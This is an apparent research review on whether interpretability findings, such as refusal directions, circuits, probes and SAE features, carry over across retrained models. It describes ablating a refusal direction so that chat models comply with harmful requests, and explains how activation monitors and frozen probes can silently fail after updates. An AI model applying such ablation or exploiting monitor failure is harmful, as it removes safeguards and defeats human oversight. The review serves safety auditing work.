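# Do interpretability findings about safety-relevant mechanisms depend on the model's training distribution?

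## What does a claim about a model's internals say, and what can it depend on?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts and how they interact. Most of this work now concerns language models, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for each possible next token. A typical finding is that some part of one model has a specific function, for example that certain components copy a name from earlier in the sentence, or that a certain pattern of activity makes the model refuse a dangerous request. Developers would like to use such findings to build safety checks, such as monitors that flag harmful requests or signs of deception while a model is running.

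Nearly all of these findings come from one model or a few, and developers often retrain and replace their models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains why it matters whether findings apply to other models. If similar internal parts form in different models, researchers can apply what they learn from small models to large ones that nobody has examined. Otherwise, they face a large amount of separate work for every new model.

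### The parts of a model and the tools for reading them

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector for each token (a list of numbers, hundreds long in small models and tens of thousands long in the largest) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some normalisation steps, and writing $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, express it as

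$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no computation itself, and each layer takes its input from the sum of what earlier layers have added to it.

The attention term comes from several attention heads working in parallel. A head moves information from one token's position to another's. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current token's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. Very roughly, MLPs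 transform information and retrieve stored facts.

Neurons look like the natural unit of explanation, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is that models encode more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts have to share. Researchers therefore often look for a direction instead, meaning a vector $r$ in the space of activations (the values that the parts take on a given input) that tracks a concept or changes behaviour when someone adds or removes it. Two tools help to find such structure:

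- A probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that learns from labelled examples to read a property off the activations.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns to rewrite each activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few entries $z$ from a large dictionary, by minimising $\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction by the decoder $D$, and the second keeps most of the entries at zero. People can often put a name to the entries, or features, that come out.

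A circuit is a larger object, a subset of the model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on some task. It describes a mechanism, meaning the internal parts and interactions that produce the behaviour, though the description can be partial.

A probe can show that information is present, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by intervening on the model. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over some reference prompts, and see whether the behaviour breaks. In patching, they move activations between two runs. Rai and colleagues give the example of "The capital city of France is" and the same prompt about Italy, which lead to "Paris" and "Rome". If putting one component's activations from the Italian run into the French run spoils the answer "Paris", the component was necessary. If putting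 its French activations into the Italian run restores "Paris", it was, to some degree, sufficient. In steering, researchers add a vector to the activations to push behaviour in a particular direction.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used both ablation and steering on 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions, subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones, and selected the most effective of the resulting vectors across layers and token positions. With $\hat r$ as that vector scaled to length one, they replaced every activation $x$ by $x - \hat r \hat r^\top x$, which deletes whatever lies along the direction. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests now complied with many of them. Adding the vector had the opposite effect,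 and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga. (Later work complicates the "single": *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, with a shared core.)

Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough push in any direction will change a model's output. A claim about one direction therefore needs a specificity control, which repeats the intervention with a random or unrelated direction.

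### Two circuits in detail

The best-known small circuit continues repeated text. Given a sequence A B ... A, it predicts B. Take the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", where the model cuts the surname into "D", "urs" and "ley". It works in three steps:

1. At the first "urs", a previous-token head in an early layer adds to the stream the information that the token before was "D".
2. At the final "D", a head in a later layer looks for positions that carry the mark "preceded by D", and so attends to "urs".
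3. That second head copies what it finds, which raises the probability of "urs" as the next token.

The second head, the induction head, depends on the output of the first, which is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two behaviors on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared (prefix matching), and it raises the probability of that token (copying). This rule works for any tokens A and B.

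The other standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In 99.3% of such sentences, the model gives the correct name ("Mary" here) a higher probability than the repeated one. They propose that the model finds all the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They traced this algorithm to 26 heads of seven types.

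| Head type | Job on the IOI sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Mark the token after the first "John" as preceded by "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", signal that the name has already occurred, and where |
| Induction heads | Send the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
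| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over when the name movers are gone |

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over their function. The whole circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance when every other head is ablated. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal hurt the circuit and the full model very differently, so even one of the most detailed circuit descriptions in the field is incomplete, although the model is small.

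### Which model, and on which prompts

Strictly speaking, Wang and colleagues established something about one trained network. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) defines a model instance $m_{A,\theta,D}$ by its architecture $A$, initial parameters $\theta$ (random numbers set by a seed) and training data $D$. Trott then asks what we can learn from a finding about one instance about others outside the sample, and proposes five axes along which their circuits might correspond. For chat models, it makes sense to add the training objective, meaning what training rewards, to this definition. The same conversations can be used to train a model to imitate the answers or to score well with a grader, and the two objectives won't necessarily produce the same internals.

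Any such claim involves two sets of data that are easy to confuse. The training distribution is the data the model was trained on, including how often each kind appears. It covers both pretraining (the long first stage of next-token prediction) and post-training (the later stages that shape behaviour, including instruction tuning, safety training and reinforcement learning). The analysis distribution is the set of prompts on which researchers found or tested the mechanism. For example, GPT-2 was trained on web pages, but Wang and colleagues studied it on sentences from 15 templates. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using random tokens, which resemble almost nothing in a language model's training data. For an SAE, the analysis distribution also includes the text used to generate the activations it was trained on.

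A claim about a model's internals can fail on new prompts even when the model hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues show this with their own circuit. They gave GPT-2 short passages in which both names occur twice, for example by adding a sentence about Mary's good day before the one in which John gives away some milk. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the templates. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the template sentences could not have revealed. The label given to a head also depends on the prompts. Heads that pass the induction test on random tokens mainly signal the position of the repeated name on IOI sentences.

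A claim is conditional on the training distribution if changing the training data or objective can make it false, with the architecture and analysis prompts held fixed. This definition covers every claim, since a network with random weights neither refuses requests nor completes prompts correctly. The useful question is therefore how much training can change before a given claim becomes false, which depends a lot on how specific the claim is. "Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small is a name mover" would probably be false after a second training run on identical data, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The broader claim that models trained on English text contain heads that copy names might stay true under much larger changes.

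The example also shows that comparing two models trained on different data proves little by itself, because the models usually differ in their seeds too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) argues that, in pretraining too, separating the effect of the data recipe from that of the particular run requires two runs of the same recipe.

### Three ways for a claim to become false

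Suppose researchers have found the refusal direction in a chat model, and the developer then trains the model further. The claim "removing this direction stops the model from refusing" can then fail in three different ways.

The behaviour may disappear. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless data such as Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions with answers, can weaken a model's safety training. If the updated model answers harmful requests, there is no refusal left for the direction to explain, though some of the machinery may remain in the model, unused. This change is easy to detect by testing the model on harmful prompts.

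A change of mechanism is harder to notice, because the model still refuses but does so in a different way. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method meant to produce such a change. It finds the model's refusal directions, disables them, and trains the model to refuse anyway, so that training has to build another route. Where this succeeds, the model refuses harmful requests both before and after the training, but removing the original directions no longer makes it comply. The original route may well survive alongside the new one, but the claim that refusal depends on it is now false. This change is deliberate and makes the model safer, but a change of mechanism need not do so, and ordinary further training could cause one without anyone intending it.

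In the third case, tool failure, the mechanism is still there but the probe or direction no longer measures it. Elhage and colleagues note that no axis of the residual stream is special, so one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Every head would still function as before. But an activation $h$ would become $Rh$, where $R$ is the rotation, and a probe with weights $w$ that used to compute $w^\top h$ would now compute $w^\top R h$, which for a large random rotation is close to noise. Replacing $w$ with $Rw$ would fully repair the probe, since $(Rw)^\top R h = w^\top h$.

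Real updates change a model less neatly than a pure rotation, but they can also move the information a probe reads. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models, froze the probes and then updated the models. Fine-tuning often degraded the frozen probes, but probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there but had moved. Accuracy dropped substantially in about 8% of the cases tested for refusal probes, compared with 57% for probes that detect personal information. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that unrelated models with different architectures can also share a refusal representation up to a rotation, so one model's refusal direction works in another only after conversion.

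However, a successful retrained probe shows only that the information survived. The mechanism that uses it could still have changed. Steering tests that mechanism more directly. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses steering to distinguish a rotated refusal direction from a loss of steerability. It steers each further-trained model with the refusal vector from the earlier checkpoint, then with a vector estimated afresh in the new model. If only the fresh vector works, the direction has rotated. If neither works, the model no longer responds to steering along a single direction. For most of the training methods compared, the two vectors had similar effects. For one method, both were less effective, which suggests that the direction had not merely rotated.

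Applied to ablation, the same logic gives the following expectations.

| State of the updated model | Response to harmful prompts | After removing the old direction | After removing a freshly estimated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant change | Refuses | Complies | Complies |
| Behaviour disappeared | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Mechanism changed | Refuses | Usually still refuses | Depends on the new mechanism |
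| Tool failed | Refuses | Still refuses | Complies |

The third row is less clear-cut because a new mechanism may also act through a single direction. A newly estimated direction then works just as it would after a rotation, and we can distinguish the two cases only by tracing the components that write to and read from it. New components might also write to the old direction, in which case the ablation shows no difference.

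### Why testing behaviour is not enough

An auditor who tests only behaviour sees just the first column of results, where the model refuses in three of the four rows. A behavioural test uses only inputs and outputs, so more prompts cannot distinguish the old mechanism from the new one if both give every output the same probability on every input. Any transcript is then equally likely under either mechanism, and seeing it does not change the auditor's odds on which one the model uses.

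*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs a very small example of such a pair. One network has four units connected in a loop, the other is a feed-forward chain, and at the chosen delay their outputs have the same probability distribution. A measure of how integrated a system is gives 0.28 bits for the loop and zero for the chain. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two networks, however many trials are run. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four does so in about four.

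Two large language models will hardly ever match this exactly, but they can match on every prompt the auditor tries. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that finite behavioural testing therefore cannot settle which of several hypotheses about a model is true. One version of a model might refuse because it detects the harm in a request, another because it detects phrasings that are common in safety benchmarks. Both would get the same score on the benchmark but respond differently to a harmful request in unusual words. Barez and colleagues raise a similar worry about updates, which can change the mechanism behind a behaviour without changing the behavioural scores. A monitor built on the direction found before the update may then stop working while those scores stay perfect.

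Looking inside a model helps only as far as the auditor looks at the right parts. In the four-unit example, if the auditor leaves even one unit unrecorded, some very different mechanisms again produce identical data at every sample size. An auditor of a language model typically has only a handful of directions and probes to cover billions of parameters, and so is in a much weaker position.

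## When do two models share a mechanism, and is there only one to find?

An auditor who finds a mechanism in one model and looks for it in another has to decide what counts as the same mechanism. An attention head's exact location is too arbitrary to use as the criterion. Researchers have proposed several better criteria, but these can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of models. Most of these criteria also rely on the assumption that each model has only one mechanism for a task, and a fair amount of evidence now contradicts that assumption.

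### Five ways for circuits to correspond

The induction head does well on four of Trott's five axes of correspondence.

| Axis | What has to match | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The job the parts do | Heads in models of many sizes pass the tests for prefix matching and copying |
| Position | The layer, or the relative depth in the network | They tend to sit at similar relative depths |
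| Development | The point in training at which the parts form | They follow similar trajectories during training |
| Relation | How the parts interact with other parts | They work with a previous-token head, by definition |
| Configuration | The region of weight space or activation space | No established match |

Two models can match more closely on one axis than on another. In Trott's measurements on small models, for example, heads that attend to the previous token formed at consistent times but in less consistent places. Trott thinks function is probably the only axis that two circuits strictly have to share, because different systems often do the same job in different ways (philosophers call this multiple realizability). A match on the other axes makes it more convincing that the circuits share a mechanism.

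This minimum is too weak for safety tools, which usually depend on one of the other axes. A frozen probe reads a fixed direction in activation space, so it transfers only if the two models' configurations match. A script that ablates head 9 in layer 9 transfers only if the absolute positions match. Two models could therefore share a refusal mechanism by the functional standard even though every tool built on the first fails on the second.

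Whether two models share a mechanism also depends on what counts as its function. Many models have name movers if a name mover's function is just to copy the remaining name to the output, but fewer may qualify if the function includes how the head determines which name remains.

### Similar representations

Comparing whole layers is easier than comparing circuits, because nobody has to find the circuits first. The usual measure is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Researchers run both models on the same $n$ inputs and put the activations of one layer from each into matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input. After subtracting the average of each column, they compute

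$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The same number comes out if one tabulates, for each model, the dot product between every pair of inputs, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two tables. So CKA measures whether two layers agree about which inputs resemble each other. It runs from 0 to 1, and the layers can have different widths.

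*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes that rescaling or rotating either set of activations leaves the CKA score unchanged. CKA therefore doesn't detect a rotation that ruins a frozen probe, which is an advantage for testing whether the information survived. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes an early success in which CKA detected the similarity between corresponding layers of networks that differed only in their random seed, where several older measures had failed.

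A high CKA score is still poor evidence of a shared mechanism. Suppose one model represents each prompt by two numbers, its topic (standard deviation 10) and its harmfulness (standard deviation 1). A second model represents topic in the same way but represents politeness instead of harmfulness, also with a standard deviation of 1. If the three properties are uncorrelated, CKA is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, because topic varies much more than the other two and dominates the score. Yet the first model might refuse prompts because they are harmful and the second because they are rude. CKA also involves no intervention, so, like a probe, it cannot show which information the later layers use.

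A low similarity score is also weak evidence that two models use different mechanisms. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks computing the same function can have a linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero, because duplicating or rescaling features changes how much each one contributes to the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows by derivation that adding enough irrelevant noise to a copy of a representation also lowers the score.

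### Sharing an abstract program

By a stricter criterion, two networks share a mechanism if the same simple program describes both, including how they respond to interventions. This criterion comes from the framework of causal abstraction. Take the IOI sentence about Mary and John, where the right answer is "Mary". A candidate program might store the repeated name in a single internal variable and output the other name. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if some map from activations to values of that variable makes the two agree under intervention. Setting the variable to "Mary" makes the program output "John", so the network should also switch to "John" when researchers patch in the matching activations from a sentence where Mary is the repeated name. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the program agree.

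Two networks share an interpretation if the same program is a causal abstraction of both, with a separate map between each network and the program. The networks can differ in size and layout, and the comparison doesn't require matching their attention heads.

The criterion is meaningful only if it restricts both the program's level of detail and the maps allowed. A program whose only step is "output the right name" describes every model that gets the answer right, so all accurate models would share it. As Sun and Toneva (2026) discuss in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, allowing any map makes the criterion trivial, because almost any network then counts as an implementation of the program. Roughly, a flexible enough map can do the computing that the network was supposed to do. A claim that two models run the same algorithm is therefore incomplete unless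 it states the variables and the kind of map.

Sun and Toneva also propose a test that doesn't require writing the program down. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The test approximates this in three steps:

1. Make variants of model A by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave its way of solving the task intact. Do the same for model B.
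2. Check whether a variant of A is closer to another variant of A or to a variant of B, judging closeness by how well a linear map turns one set of activations into the other. Repeat this starting from B.
3. Score the result. If A and B share an interpretation, a model's own variants should win only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If they always win, the score is 0.

To calibrate the test, Sun and Toneva hard-coded six programs into transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four programs sort the list and two count duplicates. All the resulting models reached at least 96% accuracy, so their behaviour hardly distinguishes them. On the test, models running the same program scored high, while the average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

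On IOI, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other on average, compared with 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family. This agrees with earlier circuit studies but isn't fully independent of them, because Sun and Toneva used those studies to decide which components lay outside the circuit. Despite its mathematical guarantees, the test can also miss a difference between two models' interpretations if their representations happen to be similar.

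### Many explanations for one network

All of these comparisons take one explanation from each model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a single network has only one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

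They first looked for circuits in the XOR network, then for the algorithm each one implements. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly with the rest of the network removed. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in 536 ways on average, for about 45,500 explanations in all. Next, they started from candidate algorithms and searched for where the network implements them. They tried only two, and both aligned perfectly with the network, in 159 places altogether. Neither the location of the circuit nor the algorithm was unique, whichever they looked for first.

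Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so some of the differences they count are minor, and the totals don't measure how different the explanations are. The two algorithms that both fit perfectly are a more serious problem, because perfect agreement under intervention is about the strongest evidence the field asks for.

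In toy networks, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. But networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per network, with no significant further drop beyond four gates. A language model is far larger than these networks but also has to fit vastly more tasks into its parameters, so these results don't settle whether it would also have many explanations.

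Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for more than one IOI circuit in GPT-2. They learned a mask that kept as few of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, or edges, as possible while preserving the right answers. They set all other edges to zero, so the circuit had to work alone. They then searched again with an added penalty for each edge in the first circuit. The two resulting circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, both got every IOI sentence right. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmarks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

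The 4.1% overlap is low, but it is about twice what chance predicts, since two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46 edges. Chen and colleagues nonetheless describe it as close to chance. In the repeated searches, 20 edges appeared in every circuit across 20 runs without the penalty, where chance would give none. With the penalty, 11 still did, and a core of 11 edges was enough to get more than 90% of sentences right.

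Chen and colleagues cut this core down to three edges, which still reach 86.7% accuracy on their own. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. The edges run from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had labelled that head a negative name mover, meaning that it suppresses the names it attends to. The three-edge circuit has no edge that directs the head's attention. The head may suppress each name in proportion to how often it appears, which would leave the unrepeated name ahead. If so, the circuit solves the task by a shortcut and gives little evidence of how the full model solves it.

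Part of the variation among circuits comes from using a weak criterion to select them. With another search method, Chen and colleagues looked for circuits that either reproduced the model's full distribution over next tokens or only got the task right. The lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 34% under the first criterion and 6% under the second.

### How much of a group of neurons is necessary?

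Safety claims often concern a selected group of model parts that changes the model's behaviour when researchers disable it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but it answers "Simba" after 18 selected neurons are removed. Removing 18 random neurons has little effect.

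Yavuz built similar cases in three smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For example, the question "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" takes two steps, and Simba is the intermediate answer. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the first-step question, here "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across the three models, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

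A group of 12 neurons has only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. A few neurons were usually enough to flip the answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that did so had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer alone: 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

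Such disjoint subsets probably don't amount to two mechanisms in most cases. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so if the whole group's effect is much larger than needed to change the model's answer, parts of the group will suffice. Yavuz found disjoint subsets in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where the preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cut-off between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the data, so this comparison is exploratory. Whether a group looks unique thus depends partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

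A separate experiment is more worrying for safety work. Yavuz gave a small Qwen model ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and selected 12 neurons whose removal made the model favor the right answer less. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held on rephrased and new questions. This is a good result by the usual standards, but when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the answer hardly changed. The neurons have nearly the same values on every question, so they supply a roughly constant signal that the model needs, and there is no evidence that they carry information about individual capitals.

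A specificity control with random neurons can't detect this. A group of supposed deception neurons could pass it in the same way, by carrying something the model needs for every answer, honest or not. Replacing their activations with those from comparable honest answers would be a better control. The experiments are small, with at most 11 two-step questions per model and one random group for each, but one clear failure is enough to show that the control isn't sufficient.

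### The same model, other prompts and other seeds

Circuits also change with the analysis distribution. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and then group similar ones. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fall into two clusters according to which name comes first. In Pythia-160M, they fall into more, smaller clusters that follow the wording of the sentence.

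The GPT-2 clusters share many components, including the best-known name mover, head 9 in layer 9, but the information that reaches this head differs. When the name to be output comes second, earlier heads mark it as the "second item in a parallel pair". When the name comes first, that mark is useless, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. These descriptions are only suggestive because a language model wrote them. The clusters share one mechanism by a loose functional standard but have two by a stricter one.

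*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) warns that pooling examples can merge several mechanisms into one circuit, and it tests which circuits carry over between variants of a task. In one case in Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for sums with three operands also handled sums with two, but the circuit for two operands did not handle three. Two studies could therefore report different circuits for "addition" in the same model because they used different sums.

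Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add another source of randomness, because each one starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per SAE, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so a good explanation doesn't show that a feature would appear again in an SAE trained with a different seed.

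The 30% figure varies with the SAE's size and design. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs and more in an older design. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with about 16,000 features each on one layer of GPT-2, and a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they used a smaller dictionary and an easier matching rule, which compares only the decoder vectors that SAEs use to reconstruct the model's activations. They also found that removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing far fewer stable ones.

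### What a mismatch between two models can show

Suppose an auditor trains one SAE on a chat model and another on its successor, and finds that they share 30% of their features. If two SAEs trained on the old model also share only 30%, this result is no evidence that the update changed what the model represents, because the auditor would have seen the same overlap if the update had done nothing.

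The general rule is that a mismatch between two models is evidence of different mechanisms only to the extent that it exceeds the mismatch between two analyses of one model. Write $a$ and $a'$ for two runs of the same method, with different seeds and prompts, and $d$ for the measure of mismatch. Then the comparison to make is between

$$d\big(a(M_1),\, a'(M_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad d\big(a(M_1),\, a'(M_1)\big),$$

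with enough runs to see how much both numbers vary. Sun and Toneva's test already has this form, since it compares the distance to another model with the distance between variants of the same one.

The baseline should be the overlap between circuits found in ordinary reruns on one model. The 4.1% overlap in GPT-2 would be too lenient, because Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that overlap as little as possible. If the studies of the two models used different prompts, the reruns on one model should vary the prompts too.

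Agreement needs the same scrutiny. Paulo and Belrose discuss a study that successfully matched SAE features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. They later learned from Google DeepMind, which had trained the SAEs, that all of them started from the same random seed, so the shared seed may explain some of the agreement. A mismatch no larger than the baseline means only that the method can't tell the two models apart, possibly because the method is noisy.

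### Several mechanisms, or several views of one?

Chen and colleagues take their circuits as evidence of competing, partly redundant mechanisms that are all present in normal operation. Their explanation of the circuits also suggests a simpler reading, in which the model has one distributed mechanism and each search returns a sample of it. Every component adds to the residual stream, so the final preference for "Mary" over "John" is approximately a sum of many small contributions. A subset of edges gets the answer right if its contributions add up to a large enough preference. Tens of thousands of edges have astronomically many subsets, so inevitably many subsets will meet this condition while having few edges in common.

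One detail of the IOI result favours this reading, or at least counts against two independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed circuit A from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges remained. If B were a complete second mechanism, accuracy should have stayed high. Either the 96 shared edges account for much of the performance, or B can do the task in isolation but not alongside the rest of the network.

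Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested the idea more directly. They used a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some distractors, then A B C, and has to produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the Pile, the training corpus of the five Pythia models they studied. They obtained 75 circuits, and those for rare tokens looked different from those for common ones. Someone making a conventional structural comparison would have concluded that the models use a special mechanism to copy rare tokens.

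Makou and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tokens. The edges that seemed specific to one frequency band also helped in the others. In every model but the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could also replace those from another. When they repeated the search within a single band, they again got different circuits that did the same thing.

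To check that their comparison could detect differences, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or answering from memory. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit comparison correctly found differences in both structure and function. The negative result on copying is therefore informative, though it covers only connections between whole components. The comparison could have missed differences at particular token positions or between features inside a component. Franco and colleagues found their two routes to the name mover at roughly that finer level, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

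Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAEs. Individual unstable features rarely reappear across runs, but together they span similar subspaces in every run. These subspaces have an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space, so some overlap would occur by chance.

If the deflationary reading is right, a list of edges or a single SAE feature is the wrong thing to compare across models. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that appear in most of several runs. For SAEs, the equivalent would be comparing stable features or whole subspaces. A refusal direction estimated from averages over many prompts avoids the randomness of a search, but it can still vary with the choice of prompts. Researchers therefore also need to estimate it repeatedly on one model before they can interpret a difference between two models.

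## Should separately trained models be expected to converge?

Researchers can measure whether two models share a mechanism if they have a proper baseline, but they can't check every mechanism in every new model. How much they need to check depends on how similar they should expect the internals of separately trained models to be. Philosophers, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers have argued both for and against such convergence, and much of the disagreement depends on how demanding the training was.

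### One function, many mechanisms

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that a mental state such as hunger can't be identical to one type of brain state, because an octopus can be hungry and its nervous system is very different from ours. Jerry Fodor extended the point to other sciences in 1974. For example, economists have laws about money, even though coins, banknotes and cheques share no interesting physical property. If the capabilities of language models are like hunger or money in this respect, we can infer little about how one model does something from how another does it.

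Bechtel and Mundale (1999) objected that such examples switch between levels of detail. Putnam describes hunger coarsely enough for a human and an octopus to share it, but describes their brains finely enough for the brains to differ. If he described hunger as finely as the brains, it would differ too, since the two animals look for food in different ways. The brains might match if he described them as coarsely as hunger, as they do when neuroscientists identify corresponding brain areas in different species. The same problem affects claims about models, such as "both models refuse, but through different circuits", which may compare a very coarse description of behaviour with a list of individual edges.

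Bechtel and Mundale also took the usefulness of brain research to psychology as evidence against multiple realizability. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reply that studying one implementation can be informative even if others exist. People can play chess with carved pieces or with coconuts in the sand, but someone who doesn't know the rules can still learn about them from a carved set, because the front-row pieces have the same shape, which suggests that they move alike. Similarly, a circuit found in one model can suggest what to look for in another.

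Multiple realizability thus establishes that the same function doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. It gives no indication of how often mechanisms differ in practice.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Neuroscience provides some counts. A small circuit in the lobster's nervous system produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern in which pacemaker neurons fire first, then a neuron called LP, then a group called PY. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified model of the circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths, including zero, for each synapse.

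The neurons fired in roughly the right pattern in 4,047,375 of these circuits (20%). Prinz and colleagues then required 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, to fall within the range they had measured in 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. They included all 150 combinations of neurons and every tested strength for six of the seven synapses. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits. Even among circuits that matched a chosen example to within 10% on all 15 features, most synapses varied over the full range.

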